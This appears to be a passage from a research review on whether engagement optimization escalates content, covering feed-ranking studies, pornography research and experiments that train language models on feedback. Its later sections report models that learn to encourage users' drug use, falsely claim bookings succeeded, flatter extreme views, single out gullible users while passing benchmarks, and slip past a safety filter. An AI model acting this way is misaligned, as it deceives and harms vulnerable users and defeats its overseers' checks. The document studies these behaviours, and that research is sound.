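In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

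Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked feed moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The ranking had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the opposing party. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political views.

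Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, which may be the explanation. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who later turned the ranking off would still see posts from the accounts they had followed. This would explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when researchers replaced the ranked feeds with chronological ones, since the ranking could already have shaped whom people followed.

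Chen and colleagues found that most extremist viewing on YouTube came from subscribers. If ranking can change whom people follow on X within seven weeks, recommendations may have created some of those YouTube subscriptions too, which makes subscriptions weaker evidence of what people already wanted.

The result has limitations. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may react differently from others. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. A shift toward conservative positions also need not be a shift toward extreme ones, since a left-wing user who moves to the right may end up closer to the center. Hostility between parties did not rise, which is evidence against a general move toward the extremes.

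### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from studies that measured different things against different baselines.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What they compared it with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | Politics of recommended videos | The start of the trail, and accounts with other politics | 20 recommendations |
| Pecher and colleagues | Topic and side of recommended videos | A harmless topic, and the opposite side | Up to 15 days of browsing |
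| Chen and colleagues | Channels people watched and how they got there | Subscribers and non-subscribers | Median of 133 days |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Partisanship of videos watched | The real user's own viewing | 60 videos |
| Milli and colleagues | Tone of tweets and users' reactions | A chronological feed | One sitting |
| Liu and colleagues | Opinions on one policy | Balanced recommendations, or a steady sequence | 23 minutes on average |
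| Gauthier and colleagues | Opinions and accounts followed | A chronological feed | Seven weeks |

The choice of baseline alone can reverse an audit's main finding. In Haroon and colleagues' audit, 48% of the videos at the top of the very-right accounts' homepages were very right-wing. That is a strong push to the right compared with what other accounts saw, but a move toward the center compared with the accounts' own history, which was 100% very right-wing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the second kind of comparison and concluded that recommendations moderate what people watch.

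Platforms also differ from one another and change over time. On X in 2023, posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one, while activists had a larger share of the ranked feed. YouTube had moved in the opposite direction in 2019, when it began to demote borderline videos, although Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked the company's claims about the effect against data on users' behavior. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, concluded that the system can lead people to such content. Later studies may have found milder effects because YouTube fixed a real problem, or because the early researchers lacked a good baseline. This may never be settled, since nobody outside the company can rebuild the old system.

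Liu and colleagues partly got around the difficulty by making their recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's, but they could still test only the effects of one-sided recommendations in a short session. Length of exposure probably matters, because 23 minutes gives people no time to change whom they follow. But it doesn't explain everything, since the Facebook and Instagram study lasted up to three months and still found no effect. In that study, whether researchers switch the ranking on or off seems to matter more.

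A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. Suppose slanted recommendations moved one person in a hundred halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale, a shift of 0.5, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would move by 0.005, far below the 0.02 that their most sensitive experiment could reliably detect. Extremist viewing on YouTube is concentrated in a similarly small group. Liu and colleagues found no differences in the effect by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a small, highly susceptible group.

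The last reason is that seeing hostile material and becoming hostile are different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, and the ranked feed made them feel worse about their political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in general attitudes after seven weeks. People may get over a nasty tweet quickly. But Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving posts hostile to the other party up or down the feed did change how people felt about that party. Selecting posts specifically for hostility can apparently change attitudes, even though X's ordinary mixture of entertainment, news and politics did not.

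### What carries over to systems that generate content

The YouTube results are good evidence against the strongest version of the escalation argument, that optimizing for engagement always leads users to more extreme content. YouTube optimized a very large system for engagement, and researchers who followed its recommendations found little or no rise in partisanship. YouTube's 2019 changes may explain this, so the results fit the view that signals and safeguards determine the outcome at least as well as they fit the view that users determine it.

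The findings carry over less well where they depend on the catalog. Extreme videos on YouTube probably lead to milder ones partly because most videos are mild, so a viewer at the extreme has few stronger videos left to see. Liu and colleagues also point out that their experiments, like nearly all research on YouTube, held the supply of videos fixed. A chatbot isn't limited to an existing catalog. It may still tend back toward the middle because the model it started from produces mostly mild text, but that depends on how the developer trained it, and the strength of the tendency can't be measured by studying YouTube.

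Nearly all of these studies also measure political outcomes, and they provide very little evidence about sexual content, violence, flattery or emotional attachment. Someone's opinion on the minimum wage may be unusually hard to shift with a few videos, so a failure to shift it doesn't show that months of flattery leave people unchanged. The conservative shift on X is no reason to expect chatbots to make people more conservative, because it depended on what the platform's users were posting and how its owner chose to rank it.

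None of the studies tracked how a system changed as its developer retrained it on users' reactions. The YouTube audits followed trails of recommendations from a system at roughly one point in time, so each trail is more like a single conversation with a chatbot than a series of new versions. Escalation within a trail, or its absence, therefore doesn't show whether the system becomes more extreme with each round of training.

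The comparison between engagement and stated preferences is probably the result that transfers best to chatbots, because their developers face the same choice of signal. If people reply to things that annoy them, a chatbot trained to get replies could learn to be annoying, and one trained on considered ratings would be less likely to. The experiment on tweets doesn't show how large that difference would be. It does suggest that ratings are biased too, since people asked for less hostility toward themselves but were content to keep the hostility toward others. Training a chatbot on that preference could reward taking the user's side.

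Researchers could adapt the counterfactual-bot method to chatbots. They would give several copies of a chatbot the first half of a real conversation, then send one copy the user's actual later messages and the others a neutral request such as "go on". If the replies intensified only in the first copy, the user was driving the escalation. However, the user's later messages respond to particular replies that the copy may never give, whereas a YouTube video is the same whoever watches it. A simulated user who answers whatever the chatbot writes, at a fixed level of intensity, would avoid this problem.

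## Whether people tire of content and seek stronger versions

There is good evidence that people get bored of content that stays at the same intensity, unlike a simulated user, which can keep responding to it forever. There is much less evidence that boredom makes people want stronger material, and the argument that optimization drives escalation depends heavily on whether it does.

### How a response wears off and comes back

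*Habituation to pain* explains that the standard definition of habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated, except when the cause is tired muscles or dulled senses. Someone who no longer laughs at a joke on the tenth telling has habituated, but giving up watching videos because of sore eyes doesn't count as habituation.

Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) argue in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* that every reward loses some of its power when it is repeated, though most theories of reward assume otherwise. They argue that small everyday rewards, such as a smile or a light coming on, lose their power fastest. In their laboratory, animals worked to switch on a light but slowed down within a single session. Fullness might explain why an animal stops working for food, but it can't explain why these animals stopped working as hard for light. Animals generally work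 harder when food comes more often, whereas these animals worked less when the light came more often.

Lloyd and colleagues apply ten known features of habituation to rewards, and four of them matter most here. A habituated response recovers at least partly after a break. It also recovers when the stimulus changes, so people who have lost interest in one food will eat more if offered another. Something new and unrelated can revive interest in the original stimulus, which may be why people eat more in front of the television. Finally, people habituate faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones, and may not noticeably habituate to very intense ones.

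A response can also fade through extinction, in which people learn to ignore a signal that no longer predicts a reward. Brom, Laan and colleagues studied this in 40 men and 62 women in *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses* (2014), using neutral pictures as signals for physical stimulation. A person whose response to such a picture fades has learned that it no longer predicts the stimulation, and has not necessarily grown bored with sexual material.

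Desensitization, a separate effect, usually means that people become less upset by something, such as violence. A surgeon gets used to the sight of blood without wanting to see more of it, so evidence that viewers are less shocked than they used to be doesn't show that they want stronger material.

### Stopping, switching or going stronger

People whose response to content has weakened can take a break, look for something different or look for something stronger. Habituation gives them a reason to do any of these, because a break or a change restores the response, and people habituate more slowly to strong stimuli. Only the search for something stronger contributes to escalation.

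Whether it works better to change a story's subject or its strength depends on what the person has tired of. Suppose a horror story of strength 5 gives a reader 5 points of enjoyment the first time, and each similar story after that gives a fifth less than the one before. The third repetition gives only 2.6 points. The table shows how much the reader would enjoy the next story if either its subject or its strength changed.

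| What the reader has tired of | A different kind of story, strength 5 | The same kind of story, strength 6 |
|---|---|---|
| This kind of story | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| This level of strength | 2.6 | 6.0 |

The escalation argument assumes that most people who tire of content become bored with everything at that intensity, and so prefer a stronger version. But a reader who is tired only of haunted houses would prefer a story about a shipwreck to one about a bloodier haunted house.

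Clinical practice suggests that varying rewards is often enough to keep people responding, without making the rewards bigger. Lloyd and colleagues point out that clinicians who use rewards to encourage a behavior commonly offer a menu of them, because they have learned that variety sustains the response.

If people mainly tire of particular subjects, characters or styles, a generative model's unlimited supply could keep them satisfied at one level of intensity instead of making escalation easier, because the model can vary its content as easily as it can intensify it. In a test that offers only "stronger" and "milder" buttons, bored readers may press "stronger" just to get a worthwhile change. A third button, for something different at the same strength, would separate the desire for variety from the desire for intensity.

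### The content progression thesis

Researchers have argued about this longest over pornography. In the 1980s, Zillmann and Bryant first proposed the content progression thesis, that repeated pornography use leads people to seek more extreme material. In the usual version, people learn to associate pornography with pleasure or stress relief and use it more. Familiar material then excites them less, so they look for something more extreme, and desensitization removes the discomfort that might have stopped them.

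In *Testing the content progression thesis*, Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019) report what they describe as the first longitudinal test of that thesis. They recruited students from 59 high schools in and around Zagreb and surveyed them five times between 2015 and 2017, about six months apart. Their analysis covers the 248 boys who answered at least three surveys and were 16 on average at the start. In each survey, the boys reported how often they used pornography and whether the material they usually used showed someone who seemed to be coerced or someone in pain.

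The thesis predicts that interest in violent or coercive material will grow, especially among boys whose use is increasing. Average use increased slightly, but the share of boys who reported a preference for such material was highest at the first survey (8.1%) and lowest at the fourth (4.6%). Changes in a boy's use were not significantly related to changes in his preference.

One result fits the thesis a little better. Preference for violent or coercive material declined less among boys who used pornography more often at the start. Landripet and colleagues say this neither supports nor refutes the thesis. Heavy users may simply watch a wider range of material.

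The study is better evidence against rapid progression among ordinary teenagers than against progression in general. Even at the peak, only about 20 boys had the preference, too few to reveal much about heavy users as a separate group. Two years may also be too short to detect slower progression. The questions covered only violence and coercion, while the thesis is that people move toward extreme material of any kind.

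The measure also relied on the boys' own judgment of whether a person on screen seemed coerced or in pain. Landripet and colleagues acknowledge that sexual experience could have changed those judgments in either direction. If some boys became desensitized, they might have stopped noticing coercion in the videos they had always watched, and their reported preference would have fallen while their viewing stayed the same. Having independent raters score the videos would solve this, but it would be very hard to do ethically with teenagers.

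### What people report about their own escalation

Most of the evidence that people tire of content and seek stronger versions comes from people's recollections. Landripet and colleagues cite an interview study in which some adults convicted of acquiring child sexual abuse images described being drawn to more extreme material over time. These accounts may well be true, but the researchers chose the interviewees because they had been convicted. The study left out people who watched the same early material and never went further, so it can't show how often progression happens.

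They also cite a survey of a broader group, in which people who had started watching pornography deliberately at a younger age were more likely to have used certain illegal or otherwise deviant kinds. The thesis predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because people with unusual interests start looking earlier. The confluence model, a rival theory of sexual aggression, likewise holds that existing traits, such as hostility toward women, lead some people to violent pornography, and that the material is harmful mainly for them.

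Survey questions can by themselves create the appearance of escalation. The answer to "Have you ever watched this?" can change from no to yes but not back, so someone who has been watching for ten years will report more kinds of material than someone who has been watching for one, even if neither person's taste has changed.

Escalating use is also different from escalating content. In an 18-month study that Landripet and colleagues describe, pornography use grew strongly among 22% of boys, who had started with almost none, and fell among another 20%, who had started relatively high. A researcher who interviewed only the first group would hear a lot about escalating use. These figures don't measure how extreme the material was.

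Another problem is that people may fit their memories to a story they already know. Eran Shor, a sociologist at McGill University, and his colleague Seida asked 122 regular viewers whether pornography was becoming more aggressive. Many said yes. But most of them seemed to be repeating familiar arguments about numbed audiences and competition for clicks rather than describing what they had watched, so checking whether they were right required examining the videos themselves.

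### Aggression in popular videos

In a study that first appeared in 2018, Shor and Seida coded 269 videos from Pornhub, one of the largest pornography websites. Nearly all the videos were uploaded between 2008 and 2016. In Medical Xpress (2018), they reported no evidence that pornography had become more violent over the decade or that viewers increasingly preferred aggressive content.

Shor later repeated the study over a longer period and got a different result. *The Rise of Spanking, Hitting, and Strangulation* (Shor and Liu, 2025) examined 255 popular Pornhub videos uploaded between 2000 and 2024. The share containing visible aggression nearly tripled between the first decade and the last.

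Both studies used the same two main measures. "Visible aggression" covers a list of physical acts, whether or not the performers seem to consent. "Nonconsensual aggression" requires a performer to resist or show distress and a partner to ignore it. The later study's figures come mainly from *Aggression in pornography has tripled over 25 years, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), which includes an interview with Shor.

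| | Shor and Seida | Shor and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 269, some very popular and some much less so | 255, each with at least 2 million views |
| Uploaded | Nearly all 2008–2016 | 2000–2024 |
| Visible aggression | Mostly 30% to 50% each year, with no trend | About 20% in the early 2000s, 55% to 60% in the last decade |
| Nonconsensual aggression | About 20% early on and 10% later, not a significant fall | 1.6% overall, with no significant change |
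| Titles suggesting aggression | Fell from nearly 40% to about 5% | About 10% overall, with no significant change |

The new result comes mainly from studying a longer period. Shor told Dolan that earlier research, which stopped in the mid-2010s, had not found a significant increase in most types of aggression, and that he had not necessarily expected to find one this time. The new sample adds eight years at the start, when aggression was less common, and eight at the end, when it was more common.

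The first study was also too small to reliably detect a gradual change. Judging by the later figures, visible aggression rose by roughly two percentage points a year. A sample of 262 videos spread over nine years would show a statistically significant rise at that rate only about 40% of the time. Shor and Seida's result was therefore weak evidence that nothing was changing, even in the years they covered.

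Sampling may have mattered too. Among the 70 most-watched videos in the first study, 12.9% contained visible aggression, lower than the later study's figure even for the early 2000s. The rates of nonconsensual aggression in the most-watched videos were similar in the two studies (1.4% and 1.6%), but the rates of spanking were not (7% and 39%). Either the most-watched videos in the first study were unusually mild, or the two teams counted spanking differently.

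Spanking, which many viewers don't regard as aggression, also accounts for most of the increase. It appeared in fewer than 20% of the videos from the 2000s and in more than half of those from the late 2010s and early 2020s. Choking was absent from the earliest videos and appeared in 15% of those from the 2020s. That rise is smaller but more worrying, because choking can kill. Hitting also became more common.

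"Tripled" therefore describes how many videos contain at least one such act, so a video with a single slap counts the same as one that is aggressive throughout. In the first study, the average share of running time with visible aggression fell from nearly 13% in 2008 to less than 3% in 2016. Measuring this share for the years since 2016 would show whether popular videos have become more intense or have just added a few stock acts.

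The absolute level of aggression that researchers report depends even more on what they sample and count. *Aggression and sexual behavior in best-selling pornography videos* (2010) reported physical aggression in 88.2% of 304 scenes, about twice the overall rate in Shor and Liu's sample. Comparing that figure with a later one from a website would suggest that aggression had fallen sharply.

### Whether viewers asked for it

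Popular videos later became more aggressive by one measure, but that doesn't support the thesis that individual viewers progress to more aggressive content, because data on videos can't show what happens to a person over time. At the time of the first study, Shor told PsyPost that the results gave no support to the idea that the average viewer constantly seeks more aggressive material. That inference was too strong for the same reason.

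The first study did contain some evidence about demand. Visible aggression appeared in 12.9% of the most-watched videos but in 36.8% of a random selection of less popular ones. Videos with nonconsensual aggression also got a slightly lower share of "likes" (76.6%, compared with 78.7% for the rest), though ratings did not differ for visible aggression in general. Producers who followed viewers' clicks in those years would have had little reason to add more aggression.

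That argument is harder to make about recent videos. More than half of the most popular ones now include visible aggression, so viewers at least tolerate it. But view counts also depend on which videos the website puts on its front page, and Shor and Liu note that a website could inflate the counts for commercial reasons.

Interviews suggest that a large minority of viewers want aggressive content. In the 122 interviews that Shor had reported earlier and summarizes in *It's a Way to Let Go* (2025), most viewers did not enjoy content they considered aggressive, but nearly half enjoyed at least some form of aggression, and nearly a third enjoyed harder forms such as choking. These figures can both be right because many viewers don't call an act aggressive if the performers seem to consent. In the full set of 302 interviews, many people found some displays of pain arousing, particularly when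 accompanied by pleasure. Women were more likely than men to say so. The interviewees were mostly students and other young people who had answered advertisements, so the proportions may not hold for viewers in general.

Shor interviewed each person only once, so a reported taste for aggressive material doesn't show that the taste was growing. About 60% of the first 122 interviewees said such material had come to seem more familiar or normal to them, but familiarity did not reliably lead them to want it. Many of the young men said they had come to dislike it more, and one 25-year-old who used to look for aggressive videos now never thinks of watching them.

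Demand can also rise when the audience changes, even if no viewer's taste does. Women were more likely to report enjoying aggression, so a growing share of female viewers would raise average demand for it. Sexual fashions outside pornography may have changed as well. Shor and Liu suggest that pornography both reflects what people do and shapes what they expect.

Pornhub could test these explanations with its own records by comparing people who watched in the same year but joined in different years. If users with five years of viewing chose more aggressive videos than newcomers of the same age and sex, and had chosen milder ones when they joined, that would be real evidence for the content progression thesis. If newcomers in 2024 chose the same videos as longtime users, the change would have come from the culture or from the supply of videos. No published study has made this comparison, so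 the cause of the rise is still unsettled.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Kirk and colleagues avoided many of these problems in their month-long trial by randomly assigning people to chatbots of different strengths. They controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's internal activity. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it expressed emotions, told users about itself and claimed life experiences it had never had.

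The trial separates liking (the pleasure people get from something) from wanting (the drive to have more of it). The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can pursue a drug or a bet that they no longer much enjoy.

Liking for the warm, relationship-seeking versions wore off. After each session, people rated how engaging their chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. The early advantage of the warm versions therefore shrank partly because people tired of them, and slightly more because others grew to like the cold versions. However, people rated both kinds about equally helpful, and that gap did not change over the month.

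Some measures of wanting moved in the other direction. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. They were 6 points sadder with the warm versions. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. People felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was steepest among those with the warmest versions.

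The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose their chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also offered people the chance to stay on, in their own time, and say goodbye. Overall, 44% did, but people with warm versions were no more likely to do so than people with cold ones. Users of companion apps have reported distress when a service changes or closes, but sadness reported on a questionnaire is a milder reaction.

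Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's trend. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern that resembles dependence. The researchers estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or roughly 25% of people with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. The figure was about 27% for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and 18% for those who discussed politics with a cold one. These differences are real but not large, and the classification counts even a slight change as a rise or fall.

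These results do not show people seeking stronger versions. People liked a warmth setting of +0.5 best, and the strongest version, at +1, scored lower on both liking and attachment. Over the month, warm versions became less liked relative to cold ones, so the best-liked setting in the researchers' statistical model moved slightly toward the cold end. If people had been building up a tolerance to warmth, it should have moved toward the warm end.

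Participants could not switch levels, so the trial can't show whether someone who had spent a month at +0.5 would enjoy +1 more than a newcomer would. A follow-up could let participants choose their own level after four weeks and compare their choices with those of newcomers. Letting participants change the chatbot's personality as well as its warmth would show whether they wanted more intensity or just variety.

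For developers, the results mean that the timing and type of feedback matter. Ratings from a first conversation exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, so training on ratings from the twentieth conversation would favor warmth less. Training on whether people feel sad to leave, or intend to seek AI company again, would favor warmth for longer, even as people enjoyed it less.

Even first-session ratings might not push warmth up indefinitely if people dislike the strongest versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at a setting of +0.28. Raising the setting by one unit added about 2.4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, and new models were gaining 0.95 points a year. At that rate, the median model would reach +0.5, the setting people liked best, in about seven months. If companies were following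 users' ratings, the trend should have flattened during 2026. If warmth kept growing well past that point, it would suggest that companies were rewarding something else, such as return visits.

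## Experiments that train language models on audience approval

Kirk and colleagues kept each chatbot fixed for a month and measured how people changed. Other researchers have instead trained a language model on an audience's approval and measured how its text changes. The audience is usually another language model simulating shoppers, voters or chatbot users, which is cheap and avoids harming anyone if the trained model starts encouraging drug use. But simulated audiences don't get bored, so these experiments can't measure habituation.

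### Selling, campaigning and posting

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write for three markets. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, congressional candidates' biographies into short campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts. El and Zou instructed the models to always stay faithful to the source.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas, some of them film characters. The model being trained wrote two messages about each product, candidate or article, and every persona picked one. The simpler of two training methods, a form of rejection sampling, trained the model to imitate the message that most personas picked. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each persona thought of the two messages. Each model went through its 1,024 training items once.

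Training made the messages slightly more popular. Qwen's posts gained the most. After training with text feedback, they beat the original model's posts in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou call this a 7.5% engagement boost. They then had GPT-4o check 1,024 new messages from each version for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share it flagged.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Before training | After imitating the picks | After text feedback |
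|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
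| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation that El and Zou report in their abstract comes from Qwen's posts, where disinformation went from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's posts became more popular, but the number containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57.

"Disinformation" here means any number that the source doesn't contain. One post counted as disinformation because it put the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan at 80, when the article said at least 78. That is an error, but a much milder one than the word suggests, and a false claim without a number wouldn't count. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "fight for the people". The campaign speeches contain the clearest example of escalation. The model called one candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before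 training, and afterward described the same candidate as fighting "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

The personas' choices can't fully explain the rise in invented numbers in Qwen's posts. Even if the personas always picked the post with an invented number, and the model copied their picks exactly, choosing between two posts could at most double the rate, to about 3.3%. The rest of the rise must come from chance or from the model inventing numbers more often than they appear in the examples it learned from.

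Chance probably affects these results a lot. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country. Disinformation appeared in 2.70% of the *untrained* Qwen's posts, compared with 1.66% in the first tests. For the untrained Llama, the figures were 5.86% and 7.78%. Differences of one or two percentage points can therefore appear without any training. With the second audience, disinformation in speeches didn't rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The rise in populism is the best-supported result. It occurred for both models, both training methods and both audiences, and ranged from 6% to 25% of the starting level. Misrepresentation also rose every time, but from so few cases that the size of the increase means little.

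El and Zou checked one result with real people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), almost exactly the share in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated shoppers' average taste resembled real shoppers' taste, but it doesn't show that people like being misled. At Llama's rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been misleading, too few to explain the lead. Nobody ran the same check on speeches, where populism rose.

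El and Zou also ran only one round of training. If they trained the new model on fresh choices, populism might keep rising or level off at 35%.

### Making news more engaging

In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) tested whether a newspaper could make its articles more engaging without making them more divisive. They had GPT-4o-mini score 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 1 to 10 on engagement and on polarization, which for this newspaper mostly meant how far an article leaned left. Among articles on similar topics, those that scored one point higher on engagement also scored about one point higher on polarization. Human ratings of about 1,000 of the articles showed the same relationship, but weaker.

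The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write a more engaging and a less engaging version of every article, and used direct preference optimization to train a Llama model to prefer the more engaging versions. On 983 articles that the model hadn't seen, its rewrites scored 2.57 points higher than the originals on engagement and 1.75 points higher on polarization.

The training signal came from one model's versions of more and less engaging writing, not from readers' choices. In the training pairs, the more engaging versions were also more polarizing, averaging 5.89 on polarization compared with 3.09 for the less engaging ones. Cheng and colleagues also left out articles whose versions had identical polarization ratings. A model trained on these pairs would probably learn to write more divisively even if divisiveness didn't hold readers' attention. The result is still relevant to products trained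 on real choices, because those choices also combine traits, but the 1.75 points may partly reflect how GPT-4o-mini writes a less engaging article.

To limit the side effect, the researchers trained another model on a weighted sum of two rewards:

$$w_e\, r_{\text{engaging}} + w_p\, r_{\text{less polarizing}}, \qquad w_e + w_p = 1$$

With equal weights, engagement rose by 2.13 points and polarization by 0.80. The second objective therefore reduced the rise in polarization by more than half and the gain in engagement by about a sixth. It worked mainly by changing features that affect polarization much more than engagement, such as provocative language and whether an article presents several perspectives. Ratings from humans and a second AI model were consistent with these results.

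Adding the objective of reducing polarization lowered polarization with relatively little loss of engagement, but giving that objective more weight led to a larger loss. The researchers trained nine versions with different weights, and raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarization by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1. A newspaper might accept that loss to protect its reputation, but a company competing for attention might keep the weight low, which still left the articles more polarizing than the originals.

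### Training again and again on thumbs-up

The best experimental evidence for escalation over successive rounds comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another model, judging from the user's point of view, gave especially good conversations a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on those labels, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

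They used four settings:

- People told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked it when the chatbot supported them.
- People asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed, which they couldn't see.
- People who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice.
- People asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

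Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The therapist stopped mentioning the consequences of drug use and began encouraging it. The booking assistant said it had booked tickets when it hadn't. The political chatbot, which was already rather sycophantic, began agreeing with even the most extreme views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

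The researchers built much of this into the setup. They told the simulated users to reward support for harmful plans, so the experiment shows how a model responds to such feedback, not how often real people give it. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic because its users always enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly. Still, it wasn't obvious that training would overcome the model's existing safety training so quickly, since the model had to produce harmful replies by chance before the simulated users could reward them.

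Unlike Russell's mechanism, this escalation didn't require long-term planning, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, the model didn't become much more harmful, but the training was too unstable for this to be strong evidence that longer horizons are safe.

### Singling out susceptible users

Because most people would not reward a therapist for harmful advice, Williams and colleagues ran a second version of the therapy experiment in which only some users were susceptible. A short background description implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the rest were independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans and behaved well with everyone else.

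To see why in a simplified case, suppose that 20 of 1,000 users give +1 to a reply that supports their plan and −1 to an honest one, and that the other 980 do the opposite.

| What the model does | From 20 susceptible users | From 980 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | −20 | +980 | 960 |
| Supports everyone's plan | +20 | −980 | −960 |
| Supports only susceptible users' plans | +20 | +980 | 1,000 |

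A model that can't tell the users apart does best by being honest. Once it can tell them apart, it does best by treating them differently, and the 980 sensible users no longer protect the other 20. The exponential formula implies the same result, because it applies to each prompt separately and the user's background is part of the prompt.

The targeting still appeared when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible, because any consistent difference between the groups can serve as a cue. For a commercial chatbot, that cue might come from a user's earlier messages or a stored memory of past conversations. Learning the pattern takes enough examples, but 2% of a large product's users would supply plenty.

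Ordinary tests can miss this behavior. If 2% of users are susceptible and a chatbot gives harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful advice is only 2%. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard benchmarks are even more likely to miss the behavior because their prompts usually lack the cues that trigger it. When Williams and colleagues ran common tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. A better test would use conversations like those used in training and report results separately for different groups of users.

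This finding complicates the idea that users determine how extreme a model's outputs become. Personalization gave each group what it rewarded, but that does not show that the model was only meeting demand. A person who asks a therapist about a craving is not simply asking for encouragement, and a thumbs-up at that moment is poor evidence of what they would want a week later.

### Safeguards that missed

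Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the model's benchmark scores, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still dangerous.

In the mathematical models of repeated training, mixing in enough fixed data kept the output close to where it started. The likely difference is that the fixed data in those models covered the same outputs users were choosing among. General safety examples may teach a language model to refuse to help with a bomb, but not how to respond to someone who wants permission to relapse.

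As a second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini filtered out harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model began to talk people out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter was less likely to recognize this as harmful.

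In the therapy and political settings, the model learned to produce harmful replies even though the filter was good at recognizing them. The model had trained only on borderline replies that the filter had passed. If slightly worse replies consistently get better ratings, a model can apparently learn from that trend and produce replies worse than any it trained on. The theoretical ceiling on escalation assumes that each model copies users' picks exactly. This result is direct evidence that a real model may not, and it is among the best reasons to take the possibility of open-ended escalation seriously.

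The study had no real users, and its models are now several generations old. Later research has used longer training. The study cites work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. The closest commercial case came in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

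### A year of nightly lessons

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained very small models every night on their work from that day, in 127 runs lasting up to a year. Most of the models shopped for simulated users in a copy of an online store. Each night, some kind of judge decided which of the day's attempts were good enough to learn from.

When the models' work was judged by the true result of each purchase, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work with the help of the user's comments improved for several days and then got worse. In the year-long runs, their scores peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

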